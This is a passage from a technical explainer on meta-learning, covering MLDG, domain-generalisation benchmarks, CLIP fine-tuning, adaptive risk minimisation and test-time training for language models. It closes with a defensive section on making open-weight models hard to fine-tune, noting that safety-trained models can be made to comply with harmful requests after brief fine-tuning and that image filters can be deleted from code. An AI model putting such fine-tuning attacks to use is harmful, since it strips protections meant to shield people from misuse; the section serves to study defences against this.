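$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta)+\beta\, G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the held-out domains, not the outer learning rate as it was for MAML.

Like MAML, MLDG takes an inner gradient step and differentiates through it, adds no parameters, and works with any architecture. But MLDG takes the inner step on some domains and evaluates the updated parameters on others, whereas MAML draws its support and query sets from the same task. MLDG's objective must also include $F(\theta)$, the loss before the inner step, because the user runs the model with $\theta$ without adapting it first. MAML leaves out this kind of term.

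### Why the objective favours agreement

A first-order Taylor expansion shows what the held-out loss adds. For small $\alpha$, the step changes $G$ by about $-\alpha\nabla F\cdot\nabla G$, so the objective is approximately

$$F(\theta)+\beta G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on all the training domains. The last term is lower when the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that a step that helps with photographs and paintings also helps with cartoons.

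For example, suppose the model has two parameters, and that $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. Suppose also that $F$ and $G$ both equal 1 at two different settings of the parameters, so the ordinary losses alone are no basis for preferring either setting.

| | $\nabla F$ | $\nabla G$ | $\nabla F\cdot\nabla G$ | Effect on $G$ of a step on $F$ | Approximate MLDG objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients agree | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | falls by 0.4 | 1.6 |
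| Gradients conflict | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | −3 | rises by 0.3 | 2.3 |

All the gradients in the table have the same length, so they differ only in direction. In the second row, lowering the second parameter helps both groups of domains, but their gradients disagree about the first. The first parameter might control how much the classifier relies on colour, which is informative in photographs but misleading in cartoons. The second might control how much it relies on outlines. MLDG favours the setting in the first row, where learning from one group carries over to the other.

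First-order MAML and Reptile reward the same kind of agreement, but between two batches from one task. MLDG takes the two batches from different domains, so it rewards what the domains have in common. A first-order version of MLDG would use the gradient $\nabla F(\theta)+\beta\nabla G(\theta')$. It would reward agreement half as strongly as full MLDG, just as first-order MAML does compared with full MAML, if $\beta=1$ and the two groups of domains swap roles from round to round.

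Li and colleagues argue that the agreement term reduces overfitting to a single domain, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the flat and steep losses from the earlier two-task example are two domains, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, and each domain takes a turn as the held-out one. Joint training on both domains converges to $\theta=0.8$, while MLDG converges to about 0.93. This lowers the steep domain's loss from 0.08 to 0.01 but raises the flat domain's from 0.32 to 0.43. The gradients conflict everywhere between the two minima, and MLDG reduces the conflict by moving to where the steep domain's gradient is small.

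The term also has no effect once the model fits every training domain perfectly. Both gradients are then zero, so this solution is a stationary point of MLDG's objective as well as of the ordinary one. MLDG can influence which of these solutions training reaches, but it can't improve on one once training has reached it. This may matter for large networks, which can often fit all their training data.

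### Images, poles and mountains

Li and colleagues' main image test used PACS, a collection of 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, starting from AlexNet, an early image network pre-trained on ImageNet. The baseline was pooled training, which combines the images from all the training domains without tracking which domain each came from. They also ran MLDG with $\alpha=0$, which removes the inner step and leaves only the sum of the losses.

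| Test domain | Pooled training | MLDG, $\alpha=0$ | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 64.91% | 64.37% | 66.23% |
| Cartoons | 64.28% | 65.39% | 66.88% |
| Photographs | 86.67% | 86.67% | 88.00% |
| Sketches | 53.08% | 55.29% | 58.96% |
| Average | 67.24% | 67.93% | 70.01% |

MLDG scored 2.8 percentage points higher than pooled training on average, with the largest gain on sketches, where pooled training did worst. Without the inner step, the average gain shrank by about two points. The best earlier method scored 69.21%.

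It is less clear that gradient agreement explains the gain. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement directly, using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, but that scored only 68.43%. The inner learning rate was 0.0005, so the agreement term had little weight unless the gradients were large. The published accuracies also have no error margins.

In the control experiments, the domains differ in their physics. One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, with one point per step. Li and colleagues simulated nine versions of this task. They trained on six, tested on the other three without further learning, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

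| What varies | One training domain | Pooled training | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 133.7 | 97.4 | 165.3 |
| Pole length and cart mass | 98.2 | 144.2 | 170.8 |

When only the pole length varied, pooled training did worse than training on a single random domain. Its results also had a spread of 73 points either side of the mean, so a few failed runs may account for much of MLDG's lead there. When both properties varied, the lead was smaller but more convincing, because the spread was about 10 points for both methods.

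The other control task is to rock an underpowered car out of a valley, and the height of the mountains varies between domains. MLDG and pooled training each failed in 5% of trials. When they succeeded, MLDG took about 126 steps on average and pooled training about 141. A variant of MLDG that penalises the size of the held-out gradient had done better than MLDG when pole length varied, with 175.3 points, but it failed every trial with the car.

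### What the related methods learn

MLDG learns the model's own parameters, but the outer loop can control other parts of training. MetaReg (Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) learns a regulariser, a penalty on the classifier's weights, meant to help a classifier trained on one domain do well on another. Feature-Critic (Yiying Li and others, 2019) learns an extra loss function that scores the network's features, so that a training step on this loss improves performance on a held-out domain.

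Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) drop the inner gradient step in *Episodic Training for Domain Generalization*. They split the network into a feature extractor and a classifier that all domains share, and also train a separate extractor and classifier for each domain. The shared extractor must, for example, produce features of cartoons that a classifier trained only on photographs can recognise. That classifier stays fixed for this part of the loss, so only the extractor can adapt. The shared classifier must likewise work with features from an extractor that wasn't trained on the input's domain. After training, only the shared extractor and classifier remain.

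This procedure simulates an unfamiliar domain without differentiating through an update, so it avoids MLDG's second derivatives. It requires all domains to have the same classes, because a classifier trained on dogs and guitars can't label cars. For domains with different classes, the extractor trains with a classifier whose weights are random and fixed.

*Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the MetaReg paper's objection that MAML-style training prepares a model for fast adaptation, which domain generalisation doesn't allow. The objection applies only partly to MLDG. MLDG measures the held-out loss after a step the user will never take, but $F(\theta)$ also trains the parameters the user will run.

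Shen and colleagues add adaptation to the problem. The developer has only a few domains for the new task, but has other tasks with many domains. The model trains on those other tasks with MLDG's objective, then fine-tunes on the new task's few domains. Their method draws a training task more often if its images resemble those of the new task, or if its domains differ from one another in a way similar to the new task's domains. They report better results than several standard methods, but their problem differs from plain domain generalisation because the model also learns from other tasks.

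### The case for pooled training

By 2019, Li, Zhang and colleagues had called pooled training a surprisingly strong baseline that beat many published methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this more thoroughly by comparing pooled training with thirteen other algorithms, including MLDG, on seven image datasets. They trained 58,000 models in total. Every algorithm used the same pre-trained network, ResNet-50, and the same data augmentation, except on two sets of handwritten digits. For every test domain, they tried each algorithm with 20 random choices of settings, such as learning rates. They repeated the whole study three times, including the search for settings, to reduce the chance of mistaking a lucky search for a better algorithm.

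They also varied how to choose among the 20 settings, which is hard without data from the test domain. One method uses spare images from the training domains. Another leaves out a whole training domain and tests on it, as MLDG does in its outer loop. The third uses images from the test domain, which are supposed to be unavailable, to show how much a better choice of settings could help.

| Settings chosen with | Pooled training | MLDG | CORAL |
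|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 66.6% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| A left-out training domain | 63.2% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across domains, had the highest average of the fourteen algorithms in all three cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that no algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point under any way of choosing settings, but in their results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when settings are chosen on a left-out training domain. They found no statistically significant improvement over pooled training. MLDG's largest lead over pooled training is 0.8 points. In an earlier version with nine algorithms (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), MLDG was behind pooled training, at 66.8% against 67.0%.

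Choosing settings by leaving out a domain did worse than using held-out images, although it imitates the test more closely. Much of the drop comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where the relationship between image and label changes between domains. The accuracy of pooled training on that dataset fell from 51.5% to 36.7%. A shift between training domains can be a poor guide to later shifts, whether it is used to choose settings or to train parameters.

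A larger network explains part of pooled training's strength. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised pooled training's accuracy by nearly four points, more than any special algorithm added. On PACS, pooled training scored 85.5% with ResNet-50, compared with 67.24% in Li and colleagues' AlexNet experiments. This 18-point difference is much larger than MLDG's original advantage, though the network was not the only thing that had changed. MLDG's advantage on sketches also reversed. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that pooled training scored 79.3% on PACS sketches and MLDG 76.6%, with error margins of about one point each.

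Many of the algorithms can also reduce to pooled training. MLDG becomes pooled training on the remaining domains if $\beta=0$, and the ordinary sum of losses if $\alpha=0$, so a good hyperparameter search should rarely leave it performing much worse than pooled training. A tie therefore shows only that the inner step did not improve average performance, though it may still have had some effect.

### Replies to the objection

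Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that such a negative result holds only for the conditions tested. They also doubt that the datasets are realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. The problem would then become few-shot learning, which MAML addresses. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

Another reply is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's versions of the competing algorithms may be too weak. RSC, a method that stops the network from relying on its strongest features, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS but reached only 85.2% in their study. The original study may have had a better implementation or chosen its settings more favourably. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that some earlier studies do not explain how they chose their settings and may have used the test data to do so.

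The success of pooled training also lacks a good explanation. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* that a standard theory of learning across domains does not tightly explain it. Without a better explanation, it is hard to predict when pooled training will stop being enough.

Most researchers nevertheless seem to have accepted the result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls it pivotal and says it made the field more rigorous about evaluation, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) repeats that pooled training is hard to beat.

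### Large pre-trained models change the baseline

Recent work on domain generalisation often starts from CLIP, a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP can classify an image without any fine-tuning by finding the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's representation. Its pre-training data probably included plenty of sketches and cartoons, so a test domain that the developer left out of fine-tuning may not be new to CLIP.

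Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They measured how closely each test image matched its correct label before fine-tuning, and used this alignment score to divide the images in five of the datasets into well-learned and poorly learned groups. They removed images with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains.

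| Method | All images | Well learned in pre-training | Poorly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Pooled fine-tuning made the model worse on average, apparently because it overwrote useful features from pre-training. CLIPood limits this by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and adding a penalty that uses the original text encoder. It beats pooled fine-tuning by 12.6 points, so the claim that no special method helps does not hold for CLIP. But CORAL, the best algorithm in the earlier comparison, still gives no benefit. Teterwak and colleagues did not test MLDG, which has no term that keeps the model close to its pre-trained state.

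Poorly chosen settings may exaggerate the damage from pooled fine-tuning. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 74.3% for pooled fine-tuning on the same five datasets, four points above CLIP without fine-tuning. Its own method scores 4.7 points higher still, and the paper concludes that domain generalisation techniques remain essential. The specialised methods also beat pooled fine-tuning in the study by Teterwak and colleagues, but by a very different margin. That study used the settings recommended by each method's original developers instead of searching for new ones, and the two studies may also have started from different versions of CLIP.

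All the methods do much worse on poorly learned images. The gap is widest on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the best method scored 24.9% on these images and a model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%. Fine-tuning on other domains mostly helps the model use what it has already learned.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on 33 other datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, in both its images and its class names, the worse the fine-tuned model did, with a correlation of −0.76. They also tried to simulate unseen domains by training CLIP to forget the styles in DomainNet, a large collection of sketches, paintings and other images. This lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%, but it also lowered average accuracy on the 33 other datasets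 from 51.1% to 45.5%. The procedure therefore removed more than the intended styles and is only a rough substitute for a model that never saw them.

More varied training data may matter more than the training objective. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of domains and found that a diverse mixture was essential for generalising to an unseen domain. MLDG can simulate only the shifts between its training domains, and PACS provides only three training domains at a time.

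Image generators can simulate many more domains. Son and colleagues generated 4,096 images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, for their own method, CLIP-DCA. They train one output of the network to recognise the style and make the output used for classification statistically independent of it. They report clear improvements over other fine-tuning methods on the datasets furthest from ImageNet, and similar performance on the closer ones.

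## Can a model be trained to adjust itself to new data without labels?

MLDG and pooled training both produce a model that stays the same after training. But inputs from a new domain often arrive together, and a batch of them can show what has changed even without labels. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or an a. If the same person's other 2s have no loops, the character is probably an a.

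MAML can't adapt a model to an unlabelled batch, because its inner step follows the gradient of a loss computed from labels. Zhang and colleagues replace that step with one that needs only inputs. The outer loop still uses labels, which the developer has for the training domains.

A batch helps only if the inputs carry information about how to label them. In the ideal case, the distribution of inputs in a domain fully determines the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the best adaptive model is then as accurate on almost every domain as the best model for that domain alone, if new domains come from the same distribution as the training ones. In few-shot classification, the inputs don't determine the labels, because two tasks can contain the same photographs with the class numbers swapped. The same is true of the sine waves, because horizontal positions alone contain no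 information about a wave's height.

### Adapting on inputs, scoring with labels

Adaptive risk minimisation, or ARM, trains a model with parameters $\theta$ together with an adaptation rule $h$, which may have parameters $\phi$ of its own. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a training domain at random, such as one person's handwriting.
2. Draw $K$ labelled examples from it and set the labels aside.
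3. Compute adapted parameters from the inputs alone: $\theta' = h(\theta, x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$.
4. Predict the labels of the same $K$ inputs using $\theta'$, and compute the loss against the true labels.
5. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce this loss, differentiating through $h$.

In practice, each update averages over several domains. After training, the user runs step 3 on a new batch and then predicts.

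Unlike MAML, ARM can adapt to the same examples it is scored on, because $h$ never receives the labels and so can't memorise them. However, an earlier version of *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that if every example in a domain has the same label, the model only has to learn to give the whole batch one answer, so benchmarks that define their groups by label are unsuitable for testing ARM.

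Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptation rules:

- **A context network.** A second network turns each input into a vector, and the classifier receives the average of these vectors alongside each input. The classifier's weights don't change.
- **Batch statistics.** Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of a layer's outputs and divide by their standard deviation. Networks normally use averages stored during training, but this rule computes them from the test batch. Each training batch also comes from a single domain.
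- **A learned loss.** A small network turns the classifier's outputs for each input into a number. The model takes one gradient step to shrink the vector $v$ of these numbers, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\|v\|$, and the outer loop trains the small network so that this step improves the predictions. This is the closest of the three to MAML.

Batch statistics can help, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose each domain adds its own constant $s$ to the feature, so that cats have the value $s$ and dogs have $s+2$. A fixed threshold of 1 separates them when $s=0$, but classifies both as dogs when $s=4$. A batch with equal numbers of cats and dogs has mean $s+1$. Subtracting the mean leaves −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, whatever $s$ is.

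### How much accuracy it adds

Zhang and colleagues used four image datasets. The first has digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees, with few training examples of the largest rotations. The second has letters and digits handwritten by many people, 35 of whom appear only in the test set. The other two, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, contain photographs with corruptions such as blur and noise. The researchers trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types.

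The table gives accuracy on the worst domain, then the average over domains. MMD trains features to have the same distribution in every domain. The next two methods adapt at test time without meta-training. One uses batch statistics, and the other, test-time training, fine-tunes the network on an auxiliary task.

| Method | Rotated digits | Handwriting | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
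| Pooled training | 74.5 / 93.6% | 62.4 / 79.1% | 54.1 / 70.4% | 20.3 / 41.9% |
| MMD | 82.4 / 95.3% | 62.4 / 79.8% | 52.2 / 69.5% | 19.7 / 40.1% |
| Batch statistics only | 78.0 / 94.4% | 65.7 / 80.0% | 60.6 / 70.9% | 26.5 / 42.8% |
| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4% | 68.6 / 84.2% | 61.5 / 71.7% | 27.6 / 37.7% |
| ARM, context network | 88.0 / 96.3% | 70.9 / 86.4% | 61.2 / 70.3% | 29.1 / 43.3% |
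| ARM, batch statistics | 83.3 / 95.6% | 64.5 / 83.2% | 61.7 / 72.4% | 28.3 / 43.3% |
| ARM, learned loss | 88.9 / 96.9% | 67.0 / 84.3% | 61.2 / 72.5% | 25.4 / 35.7% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gains as 1–4% in accuracy. The best ARM method on each dataset beats the best earlier method by 0.2 to 6.5 points on the worst domain and by 0.5 to 2.2 points on average. These figures slightly overstate ARM's advantage, because they use the best of its three rules for each dataset. The 0.2-point gain, on CIFAR-10-C, is within the margin of error.

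Comparing the two batch-statistics rows isolates the effect of meta-training, since both methods adapt the same way at test time. Meta-training raised average accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. It also raised worst-domain accuracy on every dataset except handwriting, where the error margin was 3.2 points.

ARM requires a domain label for each training example, but it may be possible to estimate these labels. In the earlier version, a generative model sorted the rotated digits into 12 groups without using the rotation labels. The context network trained on these groups scored 81.7% on the worst rotation, compared with 74.3% for pooled training.

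ARM also did well on the coloured digits that pooled training handled badly in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. A fixed model does best to ignore colour, but an adaptive model can use it if it can infer from the batch how colour relates to the label in that domain.

### Learning from a self-supervised loss

Test-time training replaces the labelled loss with a task whose answers come from the input. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the rotation. The network has a shared feature extractor and two branches, one for rotations and one for the real classes, and training minimises both losses together. On a test image, the method takes gradient steps on the rotation loss to update the extractor, then classifies the image.

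Getting better at predicting rotations may not improve classification. A small step on the self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ lowers the main, labelled loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ only if their gradients point in similar directions, as with MLDG's two groups of domains. Joint training makes both losses small but has no term for the angle between their gradients. Meta-training instead minimises $\mathcal{L}_m(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_s(\theta))$, which favours starting points at which the self-supervised step improves classification.

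*MT3* (2021) applies this to image classifiers. Its inner loop uses BYOL, a loss that trains a network to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another view. The alterations also create artificial shifts between training tasks. The outer loop trains the starting parameters so that the model classifies well after adapting. *MT3* argues that joint training may not produce a model that adapts quickly when the self-supervised loss is not rotation prediction.

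Different self-supervised tasks suit different problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a MAML-based method for sharpening low-resolution images that shrinks the test image further and adapts the network to recover the original from the smaller copy. The outer loop can also learn the self-supervised task itself. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), it trains the parameters of a reconstruction task.

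### Language models that learn while they read

Text needs no separate labels, because a language model can predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it and then check the prediction against the actual token. The model can therefore take gradient steps on a document as it reads. This is an old technique called dynamic evaluation, and normally starts from ordinary pre-trained weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead meta-train the starting weights for this technique.

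They divide a document into $n$ chunks. Let $L_i(W)$ be the average next-token loss on chunk $i$. The inner loop takes one step per chunk, and the outer loop minimises the loss on each chunk before the model has trained on it:

$$W_i = W_{i-1}-\eta\nabla L_i(W_{i-1}), \qquad \min_{W_0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(W_{i-1})$$

Each chunk is first the query set for the current weights, then the support set for the next step. In ordinary pre-training, every term of the sum would contain $L_i(W_0)$, as if the weights never changed.

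In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, so their network could predict only from the latest token. Test-time training steps barely improved the network when it started from ordinary weights, but brought it close to the performance of a transformer with full attention when it started from meta-trained ones.

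Their main models attend to the most recent 8,000 tokens and take a gradient step every 1,000 tokens. These steps update only some layers in the last quarter of the network, because updating the attention layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and compared them with transformers that use full attention.

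The adaptive model had a lower loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it also processed text 2.7 times as fast, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Training was 3.4 times slower than for full attention at 8,000 tokens, where most pre-training takes place, but 1.2 times faster at 128,000. A document of 128,000 tokens needs 128 inner steps, so Tandon and colleagues store only some of them and recompute the rest.

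Only part of the benefit comes from what the model learns from the document. The model's loss was already lower over the first 1,000 tokens, before any inner step. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because the starting weights only need to suit the current chunk, while later steps will produce weights for later chunks.

The model is also poor at recalling details. It found a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention and 7% for one with the same limited attention but no test-time steps.

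In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) measured what current open models gain from such steps without meta-training. Models with standard attention had 5–8% lower loss on long books. Hybrids that replace most attention layers with a cheaper recurrent mechanism gained less than 1%, probably because that mechanism already adapts to the text. With the steps, the models took 34–49% longer to run. On eight benchmarks, the models lost accuracy when they could see only the end of a document, and the steps recovered none of it. Saka concludes that the models picked up style and vocabulary but not facts.

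So ordinary models can gain something from reading this way, despite the poor result in Tandon and colleagues' small experiment. The two studies use different models and measures, so the difference between their results can't be used to estimate how much meta-training adds.

### Adding the inner loop to existing models

Meta-training a large model from scratch is expensive, so some of the 2026 work starts from a released one. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) updates one existing weight matrix $W$ in selected layers. The inner loss is $-\langle Wz, v\rangle$, where $z$ is the input to the matrix and $v$ is a learned target that includes information about the following tokens. A gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta v z^\top$ to $W$. The loss is linear in $W$, so its second derivative is zero and the step doesn't depend on the current value of $W$. Software can therefore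 compute the updates for all chunks in parallel and add them up. The outer loop uses the ordinary next-token loss.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave a baseline the same extra training without the inner loop. On RULER, a set of artificial long-context tests, accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose from 74.3% to 78.7%, and at 128,000 it rose from 74.8% to 77.0%. At 4,000 tokens it fell from 96.6% to 96.1%.

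Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, use the model's own internal state at the next position as the target. They report gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER over four released models. In their tests, Feng and colleagues' method did not improve on the released models. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' own finding, because they compared their model with one that had received the same extra training. If the extra training itself lowers the score, a method can beat that baseline without beating the original model.

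Ouyang and colleagues also change the inner loop after training. On a real prompt, they find the best update by solving a regression problem, instead of summing the simpler updates used in training. This works better in their tests, so the simulated adaptation doesn't have to match the real one exactly.

Updating after every token would let a model react sooner, but training is slow because each update depends on the one before. Liu and Liu (2026), in *GradLev*, train a helper network to predict the gradients for all tokens at once, and discard it after training. Their 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 for updates every 256 tokens and 2.5733 for no updates. They call the gains modest, and they adapted only one layer.

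The inner and outer losses can also measure different things, as *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) states explicitly. In *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), the inner loop takes a step on several documents, and the outer loop scores answers to questions about them without the documents in the prompt. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) trains on the model's own attempts at a problem and scores its final solution. *RoboTTT* (2026) meta-trains a starting point for robot policies that update at every observation. *GradMem* (2026) changes only a small memory and notes that more inner steps can make training less stable.

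The inner loop can work without gradients. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model pass over each finished section of text again to refine its stored representation. The outer loop trains these passes to improve later predictions. With one extra pass, their model needed less than half as much context to match an ordinary one on unfamiliar code. Training took about twice the computation, but generating text took less than 3% longer.

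### When adjusting does harm

In the cats and dogs example, adjusting to a mixed batch can be worse than not adjusting at all. Suppose half the images come from the domain with $s=0$ and half from the one with $s=4$. The feature values are 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 3. Subtracting the mean makes every value from the first domain negative and every value from the second positive, so the model misclassifies half the images. The fixed threshold of 1 would have misclassified only a quarter.

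In their closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed domains in the training batches. The context network's worst-domain accuracy on rotated digits fell from 88.0% to 63.5%, well below the accuracy of pooled training. The network had presumably learned little about how to use a batch from a single domain.

Very small batches fail for another reason. A single image is its own mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The same happens with two images of the same animal. Accumulating statistics over time helps. When images from Tiny ImageNet-C arrived one at a time, ARM came close to its full accuracy within 50 images, even though it was trained on batches of 100. Accuracy therefore suffers mainly on the first few dozen images, as long as the source stays the same.

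The failures are larger on realistic datasets. The table gives accuracy on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. For the satellite images, the figure is worst-case accuracy.

| Dataset | Pooled training | Batch statistics only | ARM, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 71.6% | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Tumour images | 70.3% | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| Medical treatments | 29.9% | 20.0% | 31.2% |
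| Satellite images | 32.3% | 30.2% | 24.6% |

Adaptation without meta-training lowered performance on the wildlife cameras by 25 points, possibly because different cameras record different animals, so the batch mean reflects the species as well as the lighting. Meta-training recovered most of this loss, but a score that weights all species equally was still only 23.2, compared with 31.0 for pooled training. On the satellite images, meta-training made the results worse.

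Adjusting to new data can also make language models worse. Saka found that the best learning rate for two models with standard attention raised a hybrid model's loss on all 12 books tested. Training on individual facts did more harm, lowering a model's score on school mathematics problems by 36 to 38 points. The model recalled only 30% of the facts in conversation, compared with 80% when they were in the prompt.

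A rough comparison across the four ARM datasets suggests that the method helps less when test domains are unlike the training domains. On the worst domain, ARM beat the best earlier method by 6.5 points for rotations that had appeared in training, 2.3 for new writers, and 0.2 and 1.5 on the two datasets with mostly new types of corruption. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the theory, which gives reason to expect good results only when new domains come from the same distribution as the old ones.

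## How can the structure be reversed to make a model hard to fine-tune?

MAML, MLDG and ARM all train parameters so that the loss is low after a simulated update. A developer can reverse the goal and train parameters from which a particular kind of update achieves little. The main use is in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune.

### What ordinary safety training leaves open

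Developers usually make a language model safer by training it to give acceptable answers, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is based on people's judgements of the answers. This training improves the model at the parameters the developer will release, but its objective, like that of ordinary pre-training, has no term for the effects of later fine-tuning. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests when it is released but comply with them after brief fine-tuning.

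*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) argues that other common safeguards also weaken once the parameters are public. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter that blanks out offensive pictures, but users can remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Meta gave its Llama language model only to people who accepted its terms, but the parameters leaked onto a file-sharing network. Export controls on chips make it harder to pre-train a large model, but fine-tuning an existing one takes much less hardware. The paper proposes to add to these safeguards by making the parameters themselves give some protection when the others fail.

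### Task blocking

Task blocking aims to make fine-tuning on a harmful task so hard that an attacker would rather start from a random network, while keeping the model useful for desired tasks. Such a model is called self-destructing. The name is a little misleading, because the released parameters are just a bad starting point for learning the harmful task, and nothing in the model changes when an attack begins.

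They measure how much a model helps an attacker who has $n$ examples of the harmful task, $D_n$, by comparing it with a randomly initialised model:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta^r$ is a set of random parameters, $M$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try. A larger $\mathcal{F}$ corresponds roughly to a larger attack budget. The formula takes a maximum because an attacker will try many learning rates and keep the best result. For example, if an attacker with 50 examples reaches 80% accuracy from the released model and 65% from a random one, the released model's data advantage is 15 points. Averaging over several values of $n$ gives a single score.

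Task blocking succeeds if the advantage is zero or less. In practice a defender gains nothing by pushing it below zero, because the attacker can discard the parameters and start from random ones.

When harmful data is plentiful, even a random network may learn the task, and the released model mainly saves computation. Henderson and colleagues define a second measure for this saving, the computation needed to reach a given performance from random parameters minus that needed from the released ones. Their experiment tests only the data advantage.

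Both measures require the defender to name the harmful task and have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red teaming, in which a developer plays the attacker to find weaknesses before release. Collecting the examples also carries risks, and somebody has to decide which tasks count as harmful.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring or MLAC, divides the model into a body with parameters $\theta$ and a separate head for each task. The desired task has the head $w_d$. The simulated attacker has a head $w_h$ and a learning rate $\alpha_h$, and MLAC trains both of these. A round of training goes as follows:

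1. Draw a batch of examples of the desired task, $K$ batches of the harmful task for the attacker to train on, and another harmful batch for scoring.
2. Starting from the current $\theta$ and $w_h$, take $K$ steps of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate $\alpha_h$.
3. After each step, compute the harmful loss of the adapted model on the scoring batch.
4. Compute the loss on the desired task at $\theta$ itself, before any harmful fine-tuning.
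5. Update $\theta$ to lower the desired loss and raise the average harmful loss from step 3.
6. Update $w_h$ and $\alpha_h$ to lower that same harmful loss, and update $w_d$ to lower the desired loss.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, which is a simulated attack. The body's objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_d(\theta,w_d)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_h\big(\theta^{(k)},w_h^{(k)}\big)$$

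where $\theta^{(k)}$ and $w_h^{(k)}$ are the attacker's body and head after $k$ steps. Without the first term, the easiest way to raise the harmful loss would be to wreck the whole network.

Step 6 makes the simulated attacker strong. If the attacker's head started at random in every round, most of a short attack would go into training the head, and the harmful loss would stay high regardless of the body. The outer loop could then succeed just because the attacker started slowly. A badly chosen learning rate would cause the same problem. Training the head $w_h$ and the learning rate $\alpha_h$ against the defence prevents this, but only for attackers who use similar procedures.

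### How labels can flip

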